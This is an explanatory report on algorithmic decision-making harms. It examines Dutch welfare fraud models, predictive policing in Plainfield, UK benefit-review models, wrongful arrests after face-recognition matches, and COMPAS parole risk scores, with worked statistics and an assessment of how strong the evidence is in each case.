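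The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story, reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years. It is unknown how many of them the model selected. If staff checked 100 childcare applications a month for all 80 months, they would have checked about 8,000, many of which were probably correct or led to no accusation. This is a rough estimate because the monthly number varied with the staff available, but it suggests that most of the parents came under suspicion in some other way.

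The model disproportionately gave high scores to the kinds of people the scandal hurt most. Its 1,000 highest childcare scores included disproportionate numbers of people without Dutch nationality, single parents, city residents and families with an income below €20,000. The Dutch Ministry of Finance attributes part of this to the benefit itself, which pays the most to people on low incomes, but does not rule out bias in the model. The state secretary said people with these traits were also clearly visible among the families the government was compensating.

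A parliamentary inquiry found institutional bias and said that the authorities had hidden information from parliament, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The government resigned in 2021. The scandal as a whole therefore reaches the fourth evidence grade. The finding that the model discriminated also reaches that grade, because the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens established that non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be checked without a good reason. It did not find enough evidence to call this racial discrimination. No official source attributes a particular family's ruin to a score.

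The Ministerie van Financiën confirmed in a later letter that it had accepted the authority's conclusions. In 2021, the benefits office tried out a new selection method on 500 applications for rent benefit. Staff could see why an application had come to them, and they told the applicant. But the wider dispute continues. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), an article by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, describes the authority's doubts about the legality of more than 50 tax algorithms. The tax service replied that the authority had raised questions but had not declared the algorithms unlawful.

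### Changing one trait at a time in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Each year it picked about 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some had to send in bank statements. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

Journalists usually have to study a model like this from its results, but the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model file after nearly two years of requests. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds but sent charts of each variable. The code behind the charts turned out to contain the data, without names, postcodes or the labels recording who had broken the rules.

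The model takes 315 inputs, including age, sex, relationships, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' remarks on matters such as a person's appearance. To produce a score, it adds up the outputs of 500 decision trees, each of which applies up to nine tests to the inputs. Each tree was trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Although a person can read any single tree, nobody could follow how all 500 combine to give the score.

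To measure the effect of a trait, the journalists copied the records and changed only that trait. For gender, they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, then compared how many people in each copy scored above a high-risk threshold, set at the top 10% of the original scores. The all-women copy had 1.25 times as many people above the threshold as the all-men copy. When everyone had poor Dutch, 2.2 times as many people were above it as when everyone had good Dutch. Changing only age moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the young scoring highest.

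The method also separates the effect of one trait from the effects of others that go with it. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists gave everyone in the data one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the difference must have come from other facts common among parents, such as a past relationship. Combining several traits had a much larger effect. People with the profile of a migrant mother were more than five times as likely to be flagged as those with the profile of a single Dutch man.

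These experiments show what the model responded to, but not whether it was wrong about any group. Without the labels, the journalists could not compare the scores of women or young people with how often those groups had broken the rules. Some of the invented people were also unlikely, such as parents over 60 with small children.

The training data give better reason to distrust the scores. PS News (2023) reports that the city trained the model on 12,707 past investigations. Only 52 of them involved people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age was the most important input, so the model's harsh treatment of young people was based on very little evidence. The city chose some cases at random but others through anonymous tips or projects aimed at particular groups, which may have produced false differences between groups, as in the second version of the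 north–south example.

About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of those the city checked at random. The training labels did not distinguish deliberate fraud from mistakes. In the city's own tests, the model was only 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means investigations of the people it flagged found violations 50% more often, about 32% of those people had broken a rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the results for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is slightly too harsh if the city's figure is right.

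Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, two years before the investigation appeared, although the Pulitzer Center story says the investigation forced it to stop. Auditors had warned that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data could produce biased results. The city accepted the journalists' overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. The code contained a test for bias by sex, age, district and relationship status, but the city had never used it.

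The case reaches the third grade because the city used the scores to decide whom to investigate, and some of those people lost benefits or had to repay money over small errors. In a follow-up, Lighthouse Reports (2023) and its partners traced people who had been investigated, including Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city investigated repeatedly. Records show that the model ranked her as high risk, but proving that she would not have been investigated without it would require her full record.

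### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. In 2019 it began work on Smart Check, a model for selecting which new welfare applications to send to investigators. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of applications with errors. It consulted outside experts and later gave journalists the code. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how the journalists tested the model.

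Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a descendant of the additive model that Caruana's team used for pneumonia. Staff could see how each of its 15 inputs affected the score. The inputs included an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims but not sex, nationality or age. But the model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation-worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, and the city admitted that the label depended on personal judgement.

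Before it could test the model for bias, the city had to decide what counted as fair, and several possible measures gave different results. The figures below, for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, are from the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
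| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The measures conflict because about 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the underlying records were labelled worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch ones. When two groups have different rates, no imperfect model can make them equal on all four measures. These rates came from earlier judgements by city staff, so the table cannot show whether the groups really differed.

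Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In a test on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

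The developers corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose staff judged 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones to be worth investigating. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25, both sets total about 50. Swapping the weights gives the same totals for the Western group, so the two groups have equal rates in the training data. In the city's tests, this removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants.

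The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the summer of 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often too, a bias the city had not tested for.

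The number of flags is easy to explain, because a model trained on records in which half the cases are suspicious will overestimate the share of suspicious cases among ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold to compensate. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance, since 1,600 applications contain only a limited number of wrongful flags for each group.

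The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers still screened the same applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center story says they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced them. If it did, the city had no direct comparison between the model and caseworkers on these applicants.

In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the project. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot with so much bias. The staff had wanted another year to improve the model. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to screening by caseworkers. One of the model's developers objected that this was "a bit like no decision", and the city's own analysis had found the caseworkers biased too.

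The pilot reaches the third grade, because the city's own counts show that the model sent applications to investigators who found nothing worth pursuing. There is no record of serious harm to these applicants. Smart Check is a problem for the view that interpretable models prevent such failures. Its developers could see exactly how it used each input, but they could not tell from this whether the old investigations were a sound basis for judging new applicants. Random checks, with the same investigators applying the same standard to everyone, would have given them better data.

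Some critics thought the city was solving the wrong problem. A council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded it to drop inputs such as age, but still wanted the whole experiment stopped, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud. Prevention might include simpler forms, which seem to have reduced foreign applicants' errors in the Dutch childcare case.

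### Crime forecasts that nobody followed in Plainfield

Police forecasting software usually makes predictions about places rather than people. Geolitica, a company known as PredPol until 2021, used reports of past crimes to predict where and when new ones were likely. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared Geolitica's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes reported there.

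Patrols make such a comparison difficult. If an officer visits a predicted location and no crime happens, the prediction may have been wrong or the officer may have prevented the crime. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) therefore excludes the places that officers visited. Of the 38 police departments the journalists asked, only Plainfield supplied more than a day's worth of patrol records. Its officers had visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations between February and December 2018, which left 23,631 predictions to test.

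A prediction counted as correct if someone reported the predicted type of crime at the predicted location during a police shift of just over 11 hours. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under 0.5%, were correct. The share was 0.6% for robberies and serious assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

Crime at any particular place and time is rare, so even those low figures could be better than chance. If a randomly chosen location had a matching crime in 0.05% of shifts, a success rate of 0.4% would be eight times the chance rate. The Markup does not report how random locations would have done, so its analysis cannot show whether the software did better than chance. It does show that the predictions were of little use to a patrol. The software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes of all types in one day, so even if it had predicted every crime, it would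 have sent officers to many places where nothing happened.

Missing reports may explain some of the apparent errors. Americans reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police in 2022. Victims' reports depend less on patrols than arrests do, but they are also selective. An earlier government study found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely than white and richer ones to report a crime. Software trained on these reports could overestimate the share of crime in Black, Latino and poorer neighbourhoods. In 2021, The Markup and the news site Gizmodo found that Geolitica's predictions disproportionately targeted such neighbourhoods in 38 cities.

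A feedback loop forms only if police act on the predictions, and Plainfield's officers apparently did not. Officials said the 129 visits were coincidences, because officers pass through most of a small city anyway. None of the five arrests at predicted locations resulted from a prediction. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," a police captain told The Markup. But Geolitica's website quoted a retired Plainfield sergeant as saying he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted boxes. The captain could not explain the claim, and the patrol records do not support it.

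The other 37 departments could not name an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction either. The software may still have had an effect in those cities, since extra patrols can lead to stops and arrests that nobody attributes to a forecast. The Plainfield case stays at the second grade because the error was measured in use but no decision was traced to it. The city mainly lost money, paying $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023.

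### Choosing British benefit claims for review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also uses machine learning to look for false claims. In February 2024 it analysed whether one of its fraud models treated groups of claimants differently. *AI fraud detection system under fire for bias against vulnerable groups* (2025), an article in the online law magazine The Justice Gap, says that the department found a "statistically significant outcome disparity". According to the article, single parents, ethnic minorities and disabled people were the most affected, and the model flagged single parents nearly twice as often as others.

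Accounts of the bias disagree, possibly because they refer to different tools. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. Only disability appears in both accounts. A higher flag rate does not prove that a model is wrong about a group unless its flags for that group are wrong more often or the group's true error rate is no higher. The Justice Gap also mentions a rise in needless investigations but gives no figures.

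In 2026, the department confirmed that it was testing a model to help select Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. In these reviews, staff check whether a person's payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, are correct. According to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion and that a member of staff will always make the decision. It will keep some of the selection criteria secret so that people cannot use them to avoid detection.

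The savings are a good argument for reviewing claims, but they come from the whole review programme and do not show that the model selects claims well. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, which would mean that nearly four in five people reviewed go through an intrusive check although their payments are correct. This could support the department's case, because a model that selected claims more accurately would find the same errors with fewer reviews.

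Staff also made the final decision in the Dutch childcare scheme, but being selected was enough to delay a family's money. Having staff decide British claims will not spare people the stress of a review or correct a model that keeps selecting the wrong claimants. The department could check for this problem by comparing the error rate among claims the model selects with the rate in a random sample, separately for each group. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, says the trial follows existing equality standards and the department will consider alternatives if the model does not perform as expected.

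## Face-recognition matches that led police to arrest the wrong person

Plainfield's police apparently ignored software that predicted where crimes would happen, but American police have arrested at least 15 people after face-recognition software misidentified them. The software predicts that two photographs show the same person. In several cases police cited the match in their reports or warrant applications, so the link between prediction and decision is easier to prove than in the hospital cases.

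### From a photograph to an arrest warrant

Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, is suing police over one of these arrests. His *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, describes how police search for a face and what they do with the result.

1. Police obtain a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. This is the probe image.
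2. Software finds the face in the picture and converts it into a template, a list of numbers.
3. The software compares this template with those of the photographs in a database, such as mugshots or driving-licence pictures, and gives each comparison a similarity score.
4. It lists the candidates with the highest scores. Depending on the settings, there may be dozens or even hundreds.
5. An analyst looks through the list and picks the person who seems to be the right one, if anyone does.
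6. A detective puts that person's photograph in a line-up and shows it to a witness.
7. The detective asks a judge for an arrest warrant, for which the law requires probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that this person committed the crime.

Many systems calculate similarity from the angle between two templates, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

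Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the probe's template is (3, 4) and a candidate's is (4, 3), both have a length of 5, and the similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. A screen might show this as a "96% match".

The software calculates the similarity score from only the two photographs. The chance that the candidate is the culprit also depends on how many other people would score as highly and whether the culprit is in the database. An "85% match" therefore does not mean an 85% chance of guilt. For example, if 20 people in the database score 85%, at least 19 of them are innocent, and all 20 are innocent if the culprit's photograph is not in the database.

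Testimony from Reno, Nevada, suggests that a high match score can be weak evidence of identity. In 2023, Reno police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's facial-recognition system matched him with a man the casino had banned. According to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, a former guard swore that staff received up to a dozen false matches a day with scores of 100%, some between people who looked nothing alike. The guard thought about half of alerts were wrong, while the casino's security director said about 10% were. Killinger had a valid driving licence in his own name, but the arresting officer suggested that an accomplice at the licensing office might have supplied it.

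### Ten lookalikes in ten million faces

Suppose a database holds photographs of 10 million people, and the software wrongly declares a match in one comparison per million. The expected number of false matches in one search is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

If the culprit is not in the database, all ten or so people on the list are innocent. If he is there and the software finds him, the list has about 11 names, and an investigator picking one at random has about a one in 11 chance of being right. As in screening for a rare condition, most of the matches are false. To average one false match per ten searches, the software could make only one error per 100 million comparisons.

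Florida's shared police database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU's complaint, and at least 196 agencies could use it. At the invented error rate, searching that many images would produce about 38 false matches. The real rate depends heavily on the probe image. Licence photographs show a well-lit face looking at the camera, while a security camera may record half a face in shadow.

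An analyst can rule out many candidates by age, sex or home town, but those who remain will look like the culprit and be hard to tell apart by eye. The complaint cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional face examiners on simulated search tasks.

### Why a witness seems to confirm the match

A photo line-up should test whether the police suspect the right person. The witness sees the suspect's picture among pictures of several "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. If a phone record led police to an innocent suspect, he has no particular reason to look more like the culprit than the fillers do. A witness who guesses among six photographs will pick him one time in six.

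A face search removes this protection, because the software chose the suspect out of millions for his resemblance to the culprit. The officer then picks fillers who resemble the suspect, and they will usually look less like the culprit than he does. An honest witness with a good memory may pick him for the same reason the software did. Invented figures show how much this weakens the evidence:

| | Suspect found through a phone record | Suspect found through a face search |
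|---|---|---|
| Chance of guilt before the line-up | 10% | 10% |
| Chance the witness picks him if he is guilty | 80% | 80% |
| Chance the witness picks him if he is innocent | 17% | 60% |
| Chance of guilt after the witness picks him | 35% | 13% |

If the phone record led police to the suspect, a witness is nearly five times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one, so the witness's choice is useful evidence. The choice hardly changes the odds of guilt if the suspect came from the face search, but it looks like independent confirmation to a judge reading the warrant application. A second witness's choice adds less than it seems to, because the same resemblance can mislead both witnesses.

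In the ACLU article *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*, Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed line-ups of this kind. In other cases, the only confirmation was an officer's judgment that two photographs looked alike.

### Robert Williams and Detroit's new rules

In 2018, a security camera in a Shinola watch shop in Detroit filmed a man whom police suspected of shoplifting. Software flagged Robert Williams's driving-licence photograph as a likely match, and a witness then chose him from a photo line-up. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

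The ACLU called the probe image "woefully substandard", according to TechYes, a technology news site. The site also reports that Williams was driving home from work at the time of the theft, which police could have checked before arresting him. The prosecutor's office apologised, and the police department acknowledged "sloppy investigative work".

Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024 without admitting liability and paid him $300,000, as ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports. The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), also changed how the city's police may use a match:

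- Detectives may request a search only for violent crimes and the most serious kind of home burglary, so a shoplifting case like Williams's would no longer qualify.
- They need independent, reliable evidence against a person before they put him in a line-up.
- A match and a line-up together are not enough for an arrest or a warrant. Two commanding officers must approve either one.
- The witness must have seen the culprit in person. An officer who does not know which picture shows the suspect presents the photographs one at a time.
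- The line-up may not include the photograph that the search returned.

Banning the matched photograph from line-ups does little by itself, because another picture of the same man will also resemble the culprit. Requiring independent evidence is more useful, because it keeps a person out of the line-up if resemblance is the only evidence against him.

Analysts must also record the quality of the probe image and, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), the number of photographs of the candidate in the database that the search did not return as a lead. If the database holds six photographs of a man and the software matched only one, the other five are a reason to doubt the match. Prosecutors receive these forms in any case that leads to charges, so a defence lawyer may be able to see them too.

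The agreement required the police to review arrests that followed face-recognition searches from February 2017 to August 2023 and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the terms until June 2028.

### Angela Lipps and the Fargo bank thefts

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. Fargo's police had no face-recognition software, but police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a search and gave them the name of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. A Fargo detective compared the match with her social media pictures and driving licence, then sought a warrant.

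Accounts differ on which image was used for the match. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* cites charging documents that describe Lipps as the suspect in the surveillance videos. But according to Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, Lipps says in her lawsuit that the match was connected to a fake ID, not to a confirmed image of the thief. If so, even a correct match could have identified only someone whose picture the thief had used.

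Her bank records cleared her by showing that she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Her lawyer obtained the records only after her arrest.

Reports of the Tennessee woman's time in jail range from four months to nearly six. Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*, a news summary that draws on public records, dates her arrest to 14 July 2025 and her release to 24 December, the day the charges were dismissed. That is 163 days, or a little over five months. She spent the first 108 days in Tennessee, and nobody interviewed her properly until 19 December. The local county jail booked her on 30 October, but Fargo police say they first heard she was in custody on 5 December, according to Particle.news'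 *Fargo Police Defend AI-Linked Probe After Woman's Wrongful Jailing*.

Lipps lost her house, her car and her dog because she could not pay her bills. Prosecutors dismissed the case "without prejudice", which means they could bring it again. Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News that in March 2026 the police chief first defended the investigation and then apologised for mistakes in it. Six days later, Reason magazine published *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed on Bogus AI Evidence* (2026). Both reports could be right if the chief apologised in public but not to Lipps.

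A temporary order now allows only state or federal agencies to run face-recognition searches for Fargo's detectives and requires a commander to approve each one, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. Both deny breaking the law and say the detective did not rely on the match alone. But the city admits in its reply that its police had no written policy on face recognition and gave no training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

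### Robert Dillon and Jalil Richardson in Jacksonville

On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, twice asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next day, an officer used his phone to photograph the security video playing on a computer screen. In these photographs, the man's face is blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The ACLU believes the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office used them, rather than a copy of the video, for its face-recognition search. A sergeant there reported that a man named Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features".

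According to the complaint, the detective had several reasons to doubt the match and left them all out of the warrant application. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer. Number-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county from the day before the incident to the day after. When the detective phoned him, Dillon said he had never visited the town and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. A man who lives 300 miles away is unlikely to be a regular at a McDonald's, and the detective could have checked the video for the scar. The camera records and the denial were weaker evidence, because the cameras could have missed a car and a guilty man might also deny having been there.

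The manager then picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. Police did not show the girl any photographs. Deputies arrested Dillon on 26 August 2024, and he got out on bail the next day. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October. The complaint says this was 69 days after his arrest, but the dates it gives are 59 days apart. These are one side's allegations, and no court has ruled on them, though the quoted score comes from the detective's notes and the warrant application.

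The same sheriff's office also helped put Jalil Richardson in jail. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville discovered that a car he had bought in a supermarket car park was stolen. Investigators ran surveillance video of the sale through face-recognition software. The San Antonio Observer's *Florida Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man* reports that they also used the photo on a fake Georgia identity card that the seller had handed over. The software returned Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, as an 85% match.

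Timecards later showed that Richardson had been at work nearly 400 miles away. In Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home, job*, he says he spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 50 in Jacksonville. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* gives 53 days for the second period, so the total is 83 or 86 days. The figure of "over 50 days" in some coverage leaves out his time in jail in North Carolina. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. By then, Richardson says, he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

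The sheriff's office told Action News Jax that face recognition was not the deciding factor, because the buyer and his brother had spent about half an hour with the seller and each later picked Richardson from a line-up. But the software had chosen Richardson because he looked like the seller, and a long meeting doesn't help a witness much in telling two similar-looking men apart, even though it makes witnesses more reliable in general.

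All four cases reach the third evidence grade but not the fourth. Records or officials' statements show that police pursued these people after a false match, but neither a settlement nor dropped charges is a court's finding about what caused the harm.

### The reply that a match is only a lead

Police forces generally agree that officers should treat a match as the start of an investigation. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a match alone as probable cause. Jacksonville Beach's written policy calls matches "strictly investigative leads". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's shared database, said after Dillon sued that it had been wrong to arrest someone based solely on a search result.

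The reply is correct, but the warning has often failed to prevent wrongful arrests. According to a letter from the ACLU of Maryland, police had received it before most of the known ones. Under the warning, officers must find more evidence, but it doesn't specify what counts, and many have treated a line-up as enough. In Richardson's case, prosecutors said that the match and the two identifications established probable cause. Detroit's rules would have forbidden that arrest, because all the evidence the prosecutors cited came from his resemblance to the seller.

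A federal judge in Kentucky has since ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested for cheque fraud in 2024 although he had not been at the bank. The ruling lets his lawsuit continue but doesn't decide whether his account is true. It also leaves open whether a line-up built around a match counts as corroboration, which matters more in practice.

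### Accuracy and the missing totals

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2019 that many of the face-recognition algorithms it tested falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones when comparing pairs of photographs. In database searches, Black women had higher rates of false matches, though some algorithms showed little difference between groups. These results are seven years old and may not apply to the systems police use now. The ACLU of Maryland says tests have repeatedly found more false matches for people of colour, women, and older and younger people. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denies that its software discriminates by skin tone.

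Most of the known victims of these arrests are Black, as Yu and Wessler point out. That alone cannot prove that the software is less accurate for Black people. If Black people are overrepresented in a mugshot database, they will also be overrepresented among its false matches, even when the error rate per comparison is the same for all races.

The ACLU published the figure of 15 known cases, which covers arrests since 2019, in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition Match* in June 2026 (2026). Osorio was not among those the ACLU had named. It seems that a 38-year-old father, called "Nick" in Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom and $45,000* (2026), was not either. His arrest also involved Jacksonville's sheriff. Adding both men would bring the total to 17.

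The true number is probably higher. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 815*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that police do not always tell defendants they used face recognition. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited, but her case became public only in April 2026. A bank investigator had sent the thief's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list replied with her name. The investigator did not tell police who had run the search or how.

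There is no national count of searches or of the culprits they correctly identified. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be one in a thousand if matches had led to 15,000 arrests, but one in ten if they had led to 150. Detroit's police must now report each week how many searches they ran and how many produced a lead, but a lead can point to the wrong person. To calculate an error rate, a police force would have to follow each lead to the end of the case and record whether other evidence confirmed it.

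## Secret scores and errors that people could not contest

Jalil Richardson could answer a false face match with timecards that put him nearly 400 miles away. A prisoner with a wrong risk score has no such evidence, because the score concerns what he may do in the future. He can only challenge the calculation. To do that, he needs to know which answers went into the formula, how much each one counted, and whether correcting one would change the result. If the formula is secret, he may learn only which answers went into it, so an error can stay in his file even after staff admit it.

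### What COMPAS calculates

Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, sells COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to American courts, prisons and parole boards. Such tools have a risk part, which estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, and a needs part, which covers services such as mental health care (Brenner et al., 2020). Some states instead use their own tools or simple published arithmetic.

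Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, set out what outsiders know about the risk part. One score predicts any new crime and another predicts violent crime, and both run from 1 to 10. The company's guide for practitioners gives this formula for the violence score, before conversion to the ten-point scale:

violence score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × vocation and education + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance

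The guide does not give the weights, *w*₁ to *w*₅. The last three terms are subscales that each combine several questionnaire answers, and the company does not publish how it combines them. It also adjusts the final score to the local population, so the same answers could produce a different score elsewhere.

The number of inputs is also disputed. The questionnaire has 137 items, and critics often describe COMPAS as a formula with 137 inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* calls that a serious error, because most of the items concern needs and the risk assessment has "six inputs only". Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) conceded in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, a later reply to critics, that the violence score uses at most 26 of the items. The two counts may be compatible, since a single input such as "vocation and education"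 can combine a dozen answers. Rudin and her co-authors also object that one question, which asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, measures poverty.

### One answer on Glenn Rodríguez's form

Glenn Rodríguez was sixteen when he took part in an armed robbery of a car dealership in which an employee died. Twenty-six years later, he was in a New York prison. He had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction and had a job and a home waiting for him, but the parole board turned him down in July 2016. Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at New York's Legal Aid Society, told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

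The board wrote that it was concerned about Rodríguez's "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". New York's version of COMPAS rates conduct in prison separately from the risk of reoffending, using the official disciplinary record and the evaluator's answer to question 19: "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked "yes".

Rodríguez could see the answer but not how much it affected his score, so he compared forms with other prisoners. "This one guy, everything was the same except question 19," he told Wexler. When staff reassessed another man and changed that answer from "yes" to "no", his score fell from 8 to 1. Journalists later tested Rotterdam's welfare model in the same way, but Rodríguez had to find real people whose forms differed in only one answer. He also saw that men with recent violence on their records had low misconduct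 scores because their evaluators had ticked "no".

In September 2016, the prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that his answer should change before Rodríguez's next hearing, but nobody changed it. Rodríguez wrote to lawyers and filed a formal grievance, and in January 2017 he went before the board again with the same score.

Rudin and her co-authors write that he could not demonstrate that the error had affected his score, but Wexler says he did. He had good evidence that question 19 mattered, and it convinced the coordinator. But he had compared himself with only a few other prisoners, which is weaker evidence than recalculating the score from his own form, and only somebody with the software could do that. Question 19 also asks for an opinion, so the mistake was less clear-cut than a wrong date of birth would have been.

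The case reaches the third evidence grade because the board cited the score in its written reasons. It is unclear whether a corrected score would have freed him. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* explains that New York law also requires the board to consider a prisoner's record, release plans and other factors. San Quentin News' *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* reports that the institute later read 168 hearing transcripts and found that most people denied parole had low COMPAS scores.

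### How often a long form contains a mistake

Rudin uses a simple calculation to argue that errors like this are probably common. If staff enter each answer wrongly 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that a form with 130 answers contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 0.73.

So about 73% of forms would contain an error. Her paper states the result more cautiously, as more than one form in two. The chance falls quickly as the form gets shorter:

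| Answers on the form | Share of forms with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 130 | 73% |
| 26 | 23% |
| 3 | 3% |

If equivant is right that most of the answers never enter the risk score, the middle row applies. The 1% error rate is also an assumption, since nobody outside the company's customers can count the real errors, and many errors would be too small to change a ten-point score. But 23% of forms is still a lot when the people scored cannot find out whether their own forms contain an error.

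Rudin and her co-authors looked for signs of such errors in records from Broward County, Florida. One man whose record included cocaine trafficking and a violent attack on a pregnant woman had a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. According to the company's guide, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score, so a long record with the lowest violence score should be impossible unless somebody entered the data wrongly or left something out. This evidence suggests errors, but it relies on the guide, which the same researchers had found unreliable about age. They could not check any of the suspicious scores.

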